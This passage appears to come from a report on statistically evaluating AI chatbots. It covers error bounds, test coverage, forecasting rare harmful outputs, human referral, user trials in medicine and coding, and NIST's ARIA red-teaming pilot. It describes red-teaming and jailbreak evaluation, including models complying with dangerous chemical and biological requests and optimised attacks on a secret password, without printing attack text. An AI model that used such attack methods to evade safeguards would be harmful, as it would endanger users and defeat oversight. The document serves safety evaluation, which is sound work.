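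In fact the chatbot made five serious errors in the 500 questions, an observed rate of 1%. The agency can find the upper limit in the same way: the true rate at which five or fewer errors would occur only 5% of the time is about 2.1%. Statisticians call this an exact binomial bound, or a Clopper–Pearson bound, because it uses binomial probabilities without approximation. The same method gives a lower bound for overall accuracy. With 460 correct answers out of 500, the measured accuracy is 92%, but the lower 95% bound is 89.7%. If the agency had required evidence of at least 90% accuracy, the chatbot would have narrowly failed, because it would have needed 462 correct answers.

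### What the bound assumes

These calculations treat the questions as independent trials. Test writers often produce variations on a few templates, and a chatbot that handles one variation well will probably handle the others well too. A standard approximate correction divides the number of questions by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of questions per template and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a template. If the agency's staff wrote 25 versions of each of 20 questions, and the correlation was only 0.1, the 500 questions would provide about as much information as 147 independent ones.

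Asking the same question several times doesn't add independent questions either. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, discusses an example from Anthropic's report on its AI model Claude 2. Out of 328 harmful prompts, four led to a response that was judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The exact 95% interval for the share of such prompts runs from 0.33% to 3.09%. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but didn't report how many were harmful. Users receive responses, so the share of harmful responses is more useful, but nobody can calculate it from the report.

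The bound also assumes correct scoring. If the agency's markers notice only half of the serious errors and find none in a test of 500 questions, the result limits the rate of *noticed* errors to 0.6%, and the true rate could be twice that. Scoring errors can also make a system look worse than it is, as the faulty answer key in Ahuja's study did.

Finally, the questions must come from the use distribution. This is the hardest assumption to meet, and a larger test doesn't help meet it. Suppose 450 of the agency's questions were simple ones about rates and forms, and 50 were about appeals.

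| Request type | Correct in test | Accuracy | Share of test | Share of live use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rates and forms | 441 of 450 | 98% | 90% | 60% |
| Appeals | 19 of 50 | 38% | 10% | 40% |
| Overall | 460 of 500 | 92% in the test | | 74% in live use |

The chatbot's accuracy on each type of question is the same in both settings. Its overall accuracy falls from 92% to 74% (0.6 × 98% + 0.4 × 38%) because claimants ask about appeals more often than expected. It would fall below 90% if appeals made up more than about 13% of questions. If the agency knows the mix of questions in live use, it can reweight its results before release, although 50 questions give only a rough estimate of accuracy on appeals. It can't reweight for a type of request that the test left out.

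NIST's *New Report*, published in February 2026 by the US standards agency, draws a related distinction between benchmark accuracy (performance on a fixed set of questions) and generalized accuracy (performance across the wider population of similar questions). Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the estimate also depends on which questions happened to be in the test. When NIST analysed 22 language models, some pairs differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A release threshold concerns the wider population, but that population still consists of questions like those in the test, so even generalized accuracy describes live use only if the test resembles it.

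Kaur compared the wording and meaning of prompts from two well-known safety tests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with those of 9,089 real user queries. Both tests are collections of harmful requests. Their prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as they were to the real queries. People who attack a chatbot don't write like ordinary users, so this gap doesn't show that the tests are unrealistic for their purpose. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare the tests with.

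### When a clean result is strong evidence

A test that finds no failures can be convincing or nearly worthless, depending on how rare the failure is. Kaur quantifies this by comparing two hypotheses, one that the system fails at some rate *p* and the other that it fails at half that rate, which is acceptable. The weight of a clean result is how many times more likely it is at the acceptable rate than at the higher one.

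AdvBench has 520 prompts. If the higher rate is 1%, a clean result on all 520 is almost 14 times more likely from the acceptable system, which is strong evidence. If the higher rate is 0.1%, a clean result is only 1.3 times more likely. At 0.01%, the figure is 1.03, so a clean result should hardly change what anyone believes. Even the system with the higher rate, failing once in 10,000 prompts, would pass all 520 about 95% of the time.

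Kaur also argues that a clean result can outweigh a single observed failure. For AdvBench, this happens when the higher failure rate is above about 0.13%. The claim is correct but less striking than it sounds. At a 1% failure rate, the worse system should fail about five times in 520 prompts, so a single failure is also evidence for the better system, though weaker evidence than a clean result.

How much evidence is enough depends on how harmful it would be to release an unacceptable system or delay an acceptable one. Suppose the two hypotheses seem equally likely before the test, and a wrongful release would do 100 times as much harm as an unnecessary delay. Then the test results must be at least 100 times as likely from an acceptable system as from an unacceptable one. This takes 915 clean prompts if the higher rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. The largest of the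 eight test suites Kaur reviewed had 2,100 prompts. For failures as rare as one in 100,000, even the 100,000 prompts Kaur treats as a practical limit would be too few, and developers would need another kind of evidence.

These sample sizes depend on two choices that the evaluator has to defend: which failure rate is acceptable, and how likely each hypothesis was before the test. If the agency compared a 1% failure rate with 0% instead of 0.5%, it would need about 460 clean prompts instead of 915. On the second choice, *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that people should use what they already know when no failures have occurred, and that it is better to be "candid than conservative".

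That advice matters when the agency applies the cost rule. If the chatbot made no serious errors on 500 test questions, the agency might cautiously use the upper bound of 0.6% as the rate of serious errors. At the charity's price of £2,000 per serious error, the expected harm would be £12 per question, more than the £9.20 benefit, and the agency would reject the chatbot. If thousands of answers from an earlier, very similar version had shown a rate of about 0.1%, an expected harm of £2 per question would be more realistic. The upper bound is appropriate for deciding whether the chatbot has been shown to meet a minimum, but to estimate average costs, the agency should use its best estimate of the error rate and the range around it.

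A better test can sometimes replace a larger one. In red-teaming, skilled testers try to provoke failures. Kaur gives an invented example of a red-team campaign that would find harm in 90% of unacceptable systems but only 10% of acceptable ones. If such a campaign finds nothing, the result is nine times more likely from an acceptable system, which is as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts from a fixed list at a 0.1% rate. To measure the 90%, testers need a system they know has the fault, and Kaur found that developers almost never report such a measurement. The agency could plant outdated deadlines in a copy of its chatbot and see whether its testers find them. It should count the whole campaign as one trial, however many questions the testers ask, because each question depends on the answers before it.

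### Estimating the chance of a new kind of failure

Besides asking how often the chatbot makes errors of a given kind, the agency can ask how likely it is to meet a kind of error it hasn't seen yet. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on the same problem while breaking German codes in the Second World War. They estimated the chance that the next observation is of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations.

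Suppose the agency's 500 questions are a random sample of real enquiries, and staff sort the 40 wrong answers by what went wrong.

| Kind of failure | Times seen |
|---|---|
| Out-of-date payment rate | 12 |
| Exception to a rule left out | 10 |
| Missed deadline | 5 |
| Wrong form | 4 |
| Two benefits confused | 3 |
| Six other kinds | 1 each |

Six kinds of failure appeared exactly once, so the estimate is 6 ÷ 500, or 1.2%. About one future question in 83 should produce a kind of failure that isn't in the table. Six of the 500 questions would each have revealed a new kind of failure if asked last, and there's no reason to expect question 501 to be very different.

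Software engineers already use this estimate. *STADS* (2018) treats software testing as a search for new species, in which a program generates random inputs and engineers record each new behaviour as a species. If testing has found no error, according to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), the estimated chance of discovering a new species is an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes an error. An error would be a new behaviour, so it can't be more likely than all new behaviours together. For a chatbot, this argument works only if the agency sorts the answers rather than the topics of the questions, because the chatbot can answer a familiar question wrongly for the first time.

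The estimate doesn't measure how serious the new failures will be, and it depends on how finely staff sort the failures already found. If they put all 40 errors into a single category called "wrong answer", no kind of failure appears just once and the estimate falls to zero. If they treat every error as unique, it rises to 8%. The agency therefore has to set its categories before it looks at the results.

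Sample size also matters. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives a bound that holds for any distribution. With 500 observations, it guarantees with 95% confidence only that the true chance of a new kind is no more than 7.7 percentage points above its expected value. The agency would need about 30,000 observations to reduce that margin to one point. The estimate is usually more accurate than this worst case, but 1.2% is still a rough figure.

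A related formula predicts how many new kinds of failure a further sample will reveal. Let *t* be the size of the new sample relative to the old one. The evaluator multiplies the number of kinds seen once by *t*, the number seen twice by *t*², the number seen three times by *t*³, and so on, then subtracts the second product from the first, adds the third, and continues alternating. With the agency's table, the formula predicts five new kinds for another 500 questions (*t* = 1), which is plausible, but minus 5,084 for another 1,000 (*t* = 2). *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) explains that the formula performs well until the new sample is as large as the old one and can become unstable after that. A busy chatbot may answer hundreds of times as many questions in its first month as it did in testing, far beyond the range where the formula is useful.

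### Forecasting rare behaviour

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, look much further ahead by measuring how close a model comes to failing. A model may refuse a dangerous request 999 times and comply once, so each request has some probability of producing a bad response, even if none appears in an ordinary test. They measure this probability *p* for every request in a test set and convert it to a score, −log(−log *p*). They then plot the ten highest scores, each against the logarithm of the fraction of requests that score at least as high. The points often lie close to a straight line, and the researchers extend this line to estimate the worst request's probability of producing a bad response in a much larger set.

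In the main experiments, the researchers tried to get Claude models to give instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the probability of a dangerous answer to the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% were. This is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% falls within it if the true probability is anywhere between 0.1% and 10%. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Low forecasts are more dangerous than high ones because a developer relying on them could release an unsafe model.

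Most of these forecasts predicted how likely a model was to produce one fixed sentence containing the harmful information. As *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) points out, this is only a proxy for harm, because a model can give the same instructions in many other words. Jones and colleagues chose it to save computing time. In a smaller experiment, they sampled whole responses and checked them for a telltale keyword. They correctly forecast whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time in 75% of cases.

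The method also assumes that test requests and live requests come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues tested it only on sets up to 1,000 times larger than the original. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, later used it on real user prompts marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its response with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. An offensive first word is a minor failure compared with explaining how to make a poison, and the largest of these models was much smaller than leading commercial ones, but eleven errors in the same direction are hard to attribute to chance.

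Schwarzer and Niekum's explanation is that a rare kind of prompt can be missing from the test but present in live use. In an experiment they built to show this, a model had to keep a password secret, and specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, while a simulated deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. When the test set contained none, the line fitted to it described only the ordinary prompts. If a model's behaviour on common prompts is a poor guide to its behaviour on rare ones, no forecast based on common prompts can succeed.

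Their remedy is to retrain the model so that its worst failures fall closer to the line. This reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold in the password game and 3.2-fold on the toxic prompts, where they changed the model as little as possible. But the training data included the rare kinds of prompt, and they tested the retrained model only on kinds it had been trained on. The method can make known kinds of attack more predictable, but there is no evidence that it does so for new ones.

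### Referring doubtful cases to a person

An agency that can't predict every failure can let the chatbot answer only when it seems likely to be right, and refer everything else to staff. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) studies a system in which one AI component answers a question and another scores the answer. If the score is too low, the first component tries again, up to a set number of attempts. If no attempt passes, a human expert takes over.

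The score does not prove that an answer is right, so experts first check a sample of the answers the system would have released. Cho and Sun use exact binomial tests to find the combinations of pass mark and number of attempts whose error rate is below a chosen limit. Trying many combinations raises the chance that a bad one passes by luck, so they correct for this. They then choose the approved combination that leaves the least work for experts.

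With an error limit of 5%, the share of questions about financial reports that the system could answer alone rose from 2.5% to 24.17% as experts checked more answers. The error rate among released answers stayed around 1.2%. The share rose because the experts had collected enough evidence to justify trusting the AI with more of the work, not because the AI had improved. Simpler rules, which released an answer after several high scores, either broke the 5% limit or handled at most 1.3% of the questions.

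*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps using tools. READY is a procedure from the company Scale AI for deciding whether an agent, together with its human reviewers, is reliable enough to use. In the trial, 16 agents examined 750 patient records and answered questions such as whether a patient had developed a kidney injury after a scan. If an agent's stated confidence in an answer was above a cut-off, the answer went through automatically. The rest would go to a clinician.

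The researchers set a reliability target of 76%, chose each agent's cut-off using half of the cases, and then tested that fixed cut-off on the other half. An agent qualified only if the lower 95% bound on the reliability of the whole arrangement, not just the measured average (the *point estimate*), reached 76%.

| Agent | Accuracy alone | Sent to review | Estimated reliability with review | Lower bound | Qualified |
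|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | yes |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 69.9% | 41.6% | 79.6% | 76.4% | yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | no |

GLM-5.2 was one of the three most accurate agents when working alone, and its estimated reliability was above the target. It failed because the lower bound on that estimate was only 72.5%. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more human review because its stated confidence predicted its errors less well.

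Choosing cut-offs on point estimates generally worked badly. A cut-off that just reaches the target on one set of cases often does so partly by luck, and it needs a margin for its lower bound to clear the target on new cases. When the researchers chose cut-offs that just met the target, only 46% qualified across the range of targets they tried. When they aimed five percentage points higher, 95% qualified, but more cases went to human review. A margin of at least 7.5 points would have let GLM-5.2 qualify at the 76% target, with 32% of its cases going to review. But the researchers know this only from looking at the second half of the cases, so under their own rules they would need a new set of cases to confirm it.

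All these results assume that clinicians correctly resolve 90% of the cases sent to them, which nobody measured. Claude Sonnet 5 would still qualify if clinicians were right only 68% of the time, but GPT-5.6-Luna would qualify only if they were right at least 89% of the time. The trial therefore supports using lower bounds better than it supports using any particular agent. An agency copying the procedure would have to measure how often its own reviewers resolve referred cases correctly.

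Referral helps with unanticipated cases only if the system detects that they are unusual, and a chatbot can be confidently wrong about a question unlike any in its test. It is safer to let the chatbot answer only the types of question that the agency has tested and refer all others. The agency then has to test how often the chatbot misclassifies a new type of question as a familiar one.

### Failures that nobody has imagined

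The agency can measure a rare failure it already knows about if it can pay for a large enough sample. For example, staff who know that the chatbot can give a wrong deadline can write thousands of questions about deadlines, mark the answers against the rules, and set a limit on the error rate.

Testers can't do any of this for a failure nobody has imagined, and they might not notice it even if it happened during a test. Suppose a woman uses a shared computer to ask how to claim benefits separately from her partner. The chatbot answers correctly, and her partner later finds the conversation. Markers who check answers against the rules would record a success. Ten thousand more successes recorded this way would lower the upper bound on the error rate without reducing the danger.

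In Kaur's mathematical version of the problem, a system could fail on exactly those requests that are almost absent from the test but make up nearly all of live use. A clean test result therefore sets no upper limit on failures in live use without an assumption connecting the two. The simplest such assumption is a limit on how much of live use the test has missed. If the agency assumes that at most 2% of live questions are of kinds outside its test, and that the test represents the other 98% fairly, then after 500 clean questions the failure rate could be as high as 0.98 × 0.6% + 2%, or about 2.6%. Even an endless supply of clean test questions would only reduce the figure to 2%, because that part comes from the assumption.

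The Good–Turing estimate can help check the 2%, but only with a sample from real use and markers who would recognise something new. Before release, the agency lacks a full sample of real use and cannot be sure of its markers. It can still reduce the damage an unimagined failure might do. If the chatbot cannot submit, change or cancel a claim, failures that depend on those actions are impossible, including ones nobody has thought of, though claimants who act on bad advice are still at risk.

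## What happens to performance when people use the system?

A correct answer helps a claimant only if she gives the chatbot the facts it needs, picks out the advice that matters and acts on it. Her result, the assisted outcome, can therefore be much worse than you would expect from the chatbot's test score. It can also be better, because people sometimes catch its errors. To find out which, evaluators have to give the chatbot to some people and not to others, and compare what the two groups do.

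### A medical chatbot and the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about illness at home, such as one in which a student's severe headache starts at the cinema, and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions.

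The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three language models or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service site. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, and each group produced 600 responses.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
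|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one when talking to a person | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Person names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Person picks the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

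The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition (the share who did divided by the share who didn't) were 1.76 times those of the people with chatbots. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing what to do, and only about 43% of all responses were right.

Part of the drop from around 95% to under 34.5% may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, so a model that listed several possibilities had more chances to be right than a person, who named 1.33 conditions on average. The scoring doesn't explain why the control group did better, because its members filled in the same form.

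The transcripts show that some accuracy was lost in the conversation itself. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 users left necessary information out of their first message. Only seven of those users added more symptoms later. One person with the gallstones scenario never gave the location, severity or frequency of the pain, which a doctor would have asked about. The models also made mistakes, such as recommending the Australian emergency number to a user in Britain. Two people described the same bleed around the brain to GPT-4o in similar words, with a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. GPT-4o advised one of them to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

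The second loss came when people chose among the suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions people finally wrote down, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random.

The participants were paid £2.25 to imagine an illness, and might have been more careful or more frightened if the symptoms had been their own. Bean and colleagues collected the data between August and October 2024, so the models are now more than two years old. Newer models would score higher on their own, and one that asked good follow-up questions could recover some of the missing information. Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether such gains would reach users. Their percentages are therefore a poor estimate of how people do with today's chatbots, but a good reason to measure how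 they do.

### Why exam questions and simulated patients missed the problem

Developers often test medical models on licensing-exam questions. Bean and colleagues took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a widely used collection, and compared each model's score with the results of the people using it. The models usually scored at least 60%, which is a pass. In several cases a model scored above 80% on a topic where fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right. The writer of an exam question has already provided the patient's details, left out most irrelevant information and listed possible answers. Users in the trial had to do much of this themselves.

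Having another language model play the patient is cheaper than recruiting people. The researchers told GPT-4o to act as a patient without medical knowledge, gave it a scenario and had it consult each of the three models, for a total of 300 consultations. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right action 57.3% of the time, both well above the rates for real participants. They also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did.

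Simulated patients would still be useful if they struggled with the same scenarios as people. To check this, the researchers fitted a line relating human accuracy to simulated accuracy. A slope of 1 would mean that the two rise point for point. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for choosing an action, and zero or slightly negative for naming conditions.

Mondal and Bhardwaj nevertheless recommend simulated users, mainly to explore effects that would take months to appear in people. They would first calibrate the simulator against data from real use, and would never certify a system on simulated results alone. That seems right. The benefits agency could use simulated claimants to find faults cheaply, but it shouldn't count successes in simulation towards an acceptance threshold.

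### A tool for clinicians in Kenya

Clinicians should get more out of an AI system than the public does, because they know which facts matter. Penda Health, a network of low-cost clinics in Nairobi, tested this with a tool called AI Consult. It runs on GPT-4o, one of the models in the British trial, and automatically checks the clinician's notes during the visit. It then shows a green tick, a yellow bell for moderate concerns, or a red pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge. An earlier version worked only when clinicians pressed a button, and they used it in about 60% of visits.

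*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda had given the AI tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic. A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which clinicians had it, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits.

| Type of error | Reduction in first month | Reduction afterwards |
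|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Ordering tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

These are relative reductions. The published figures imply that, in the later period, treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to 49%, and diagnostic errors from about 35% to 29%.

In the first month, clinicians received training but little encouragement to use the tool. Between 35% and 40% of their visits ended with a red alert unresolved, about the same as in the control group, where the tool recorded its alerts without showing them. Penda then appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to promote the tool, coached people who ignored alerts, and told clinicians how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, while it stayed at 40% in the control group.

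Korom and colleagues credit much of the improvement to this campaign. It probably helped, but Penda didn't randomise the coaching, and during the first month its engineers also fixed software that had been delivering advice too slowly. The uncertainty ranges for the two periods overlap as well.

Some of the improvement may also have been in the notes rather than the care, because the doctors judged care from written notes and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller ones. The doctors' agreement with each other was only fair. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis. Visits with AI Consult took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes against 13.0. In follow-up calls eight days later, 3.8% of the AI group's patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the control group. Only about 39% of patients answered the call, and the difference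 could easily be chance.

A later trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), used patients' health as its main outcome. It randomised 103 clinicians at 16 Penda clinics and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the uncertainty range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the tool may not have prevented any failures.

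As in the first study, experts rated the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans better. They also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged about 92% of the advice safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and ignored it in 23.2%. The experts found no justification for 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it. This trial offered no incentives to use the tool, so it can't show what would have happened with the earlier coaching.

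The average also shows little about how individual patients fared. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a clinician in Nairobi who credits AI Consult with helping her catch an infant's heart defect. A count of treatment failures within 14 days might not reflect a benefit like that.

### Measured speed and perceived speed

People's impressions are an unreliable substitute for measuring the outcome. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen software developers listed 246 real tasks in large projects they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI tools.

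Tasks took 19% longer when the developers were allowed to use AI. They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40%. The developers were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longest, so their mistake was specific to how AI affected their speed.

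Becker and colleagues found several likely causes. The developers already knew the code very well, and much of the important information about it was not written down. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent time checking and tidying its work. The researchers warned against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code.

The slowdown applies to the tools of early 2025. A follow-up by METR (2026) began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. The estimate for the original group had gone from a slowdown to a speed-up of similar size, although *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI coding, describes it as essentially unchanged.

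METR considers even the new figures unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and lower pay may also have put people off. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The study therefore missed many of the cases where AI helped most, and METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger. An organisation that wants a fair control group should run its trial before its staff come to depend on the system.

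Time per task can also leave out work that one person passes to another. *Vibe Coding* cites records from 22,000 developers in which individual output rose with AI, but code-review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change rose several times faster. Access to AI wasn't randomised, so other changes may be partly responsible, but the records are still a good reason to count reviewers' time as well as that of the code's author.

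### What counts as an improvement

Mondal and Bhardwaj propose a general measure that would cover all these cases. They define a system's *utility* as the change in a person's ability to reach a goal, compared with either what the person could do now without the system or what they could do before ever using it. A student who writes a better essay with a chatbot has improved by the first comparison, but by the second only if she also writes better weeks later without it.

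The Penda clinicians may have improved in both ways. The share of visits in which AI Consult's first check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35% in the group that could see its advice, and stayed at 45–50% in the control group. This suggests that clinicians had learned to avoid some mistakes before the tool pointed them out, although they may partly have learned to write notes that triggered fewer alerts. Other users may lose skills by relying on a system, and a trial that tests people only while they have the system would not detect that loss.

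In one of the 28 deployments that Mondal and Bhardwaj collected, about 40% of the code completions from GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant, contained a known type of security weakness. Ordinary tests that check whether code runs do not detect these weaknesses. In another deployment, programming students followed Copilot's wrong suggestions and then spent a long time debugging without success.

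The collection provides some evidence that good test scores often fail to bring practical benefits, but it is weaker than you would expect from the number of cases. The paper gives that number as 28, 25 and 24 in different places. Several of the systems are not generative AI, including a hospital model that missed 67% of sepsis cases and COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Some cases are not deployments, such as an argument from older research on memory that AI-written summaries "plausibly" weaken learning. The randomised trials are fewer, but they provide better evidence.

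### Setting a threshold on the assisted outcome

Suppose 1,000 people must appeal against a benefits decision within a month. The agency's chatbot would give 92% of them the right advice if it had all the facts, but only 75% supply those facts. Of those who get the right advice, 80% understand it, and 90% of those appeal in time. Among everyone else, 25% manage to appeal anyway, perhaps with help from a friend. The table compares this chatbot with two improved versions.

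| Claimants who… | Current chatbot | Accuracy raised to 98% | Chatbot asks for missing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| would get the right advice if they gave all the facts | 920 | 980 | 920 |
| also give those facts | 690 | 735 | 874 |
| understand the advice | 552 | 588 | 699 |
| appeal in time because of it | 497 | 529 | 629 |
| appeal in time anyway | 112 | 103 | 75 |
| **appeal in time, total** | **609** | **632** | **704** |

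If 650 of every 1,000 people who phone the agency appeal in time, a chatbot that is right 92% of the time does worse than the telephone line. Raising its accuracy to 98% doesn't change that, but asking claimants for missing facts does if it persuades 95% of them to supply those facts. These percentages are invented, and the agency would need a trial to learn the real ones.

In the trial, the agency would randomly offer claimants either the chatbot or the telephone line, and count how many in each group appeal in time. It should count everyone in their assigned group, even those who never open the chatbot, because the people who persist with it may be unusually capable. If caseworkers use the system instead, the agency should randomise caseworkers, as Penda did with clinicians, because a caseworker who has learned something from the system can't unlearn it before handling a claim without it.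 That trial would need enough caseworkers as well as enough cases.

The control group should have access to the comparator, which in the British medical trial was search engines and the NHS website. If the researchers had forbidden those, the chatbots might have looked helpful.

The agency then sets its threshold on the difference between the groups. It might require the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to be above zero. If 70% of the chatbot group and 65% of the telephone group appeal in time, the chatbot is 5 points better. With 300 people in each group, the interval runs from about 2.5 points worse to 12.5 points better, so the chatbot fails. With 1,000 in each group, it runs from about 0.9 to 9.1 points better, so the chatbot passes.

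Before seeing any results, the agency should choose a decision or an action as the outcome rather than satisfaction, which can be higher when results are worse. In the British trial, people who used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to recommend chatbots for medical questions, although they had done worse at naming conditions. Among Penda's patients, 7.9% sought care elsewhere when a clinician had given them inappropriate medicines, compared with 12.3% when all their medicines were appropriate.

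The outcome that matters most may be too rare to measure reliably. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting a modest change in deaths and hospital admissions would require more than 100,000 patients. The agency has the same difficulty with evictions. Appeals made in time are common enough to measure and closely enough linked to evictions to be a sensible basis for the threshold. A well-written clinical note is less closely linked to a patient's recovery. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) highlighted the better decisions in its headline, although the trial's main outcome had not changed significantly.

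### Over-reliance, ignored advice and differences between groups

*Over-reliance* means following a system's advice when it is wrong. The opposite mistake is ignoring advice that is right. Let *a* be the share of advice that is right, *r* the share of people who act correctly after right advice, and *s* the share who act correctly despite wrong advice. The share who act correctly overall is then

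*a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *s*

An agency could add a warning that tells people to double-check the chatbot. Suppose the warning helps people catch more errors, raising *s* from 20% to 50%, but also makes them doubt good advice, lowering *r* from 90% to 80%. If 92% of the advice is right, the warning reduces correct actions from 84% to 78%. If 60% is right, it increases them from 62% to 68%. The two effects cancel out when 75% of the advice is right. If following wrong advice does more harm than ignoring right advice, the warning is also worthwhile at some accuracies above 75%.

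A trial therefore has to record separately what people did after right advice and after wrong advice. Real use of a good system may produce too few wrong answers to study. The agency can instead give volunteers invented cases and plant some wrong answers among the chatbot's replies, which would be unethical with real claimants. Ignored advice is easier to study in live use. Penda tracked unresolved alerts and then asked whether clinicians had not seen them, not read them, or disagreed with them.

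Averages can hide large differences in how people respond. During Penda's campaign, the tenth of clinicians who were best at resolving alerts went from leaving alerts unresolved in 20% of visits to leaving none. The clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved got worse towards the end, so their patients gained little from the average improvement. Korom and colleagues suspect these clinicians had generally lost interest.

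The benefits agency's minimums for particular groups should therefore cover appeals made in time as well as accuracy. If people writing in a second language make up 5% of claimants, a trial with 1,000 people in each arm would include only about 50 of them per arm. Their result would be uncertain by about 18 percentage points either way, which is too much to show whether the chatbot helps or harms them. To find out, the agency would have to recruit far more of them than their 5% share would provide.

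## How can realistic use be tested before release?

In a randomised trial, some real claimants will get bad advice. Before starting one, the benefits agency can run a *field test*, in which volunteers use the chatbot for realistic purposes and evaluators record what happens, without anyone missing a real deadline. But the agency has to decide what the volunteers will try to do, who will judge their conversations, and how to turn those judgements into a score it can compare with a threshold.

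Two government programmes reported on different ways of testing realistic use in 2025. In the United States, NIST had people use AI systems for everyday tasks it had chosen. In Singapore, companies let outside testing firms examine products, most of them already in use, with questions the testing firms had collected, written or generated.

### NIST's three scenarios

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes NIST's ARIA pilot. Five organisations submitted seven AI systems, and each system was tested in at least one of three scenarios. Every scenario was a harmless stand-in for a more serious risk.

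| Scenario | What field testers did | What red teamers tried to provoke | Stands in for | Fixed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | Asked about a series without wanting the plot revealed | Spoilers | Leaks of private, proprietary or dangerous information | 3 |
| Meal Planner | Planned a meal around their diet or preferences | Recipes with forbidden ingredients | Harm from personalisation, such as bias | 8 |
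| Pathfinder | Planned a trip | Invented places or impossible routes | False statements made with confidence | 5 |

NIST used three kinds of test in each scenario. In model testing, a single engineer typically ran a script of fixed prompts, such as a request for hamburgers and hot dogs "for a vegetarian". In red teaming, people tried to make the system break its rules, for example by getting it to give driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu. In field testing, people warmed up with a "free play" session on any topic, then chatted with the system until they felt they had what they needed.

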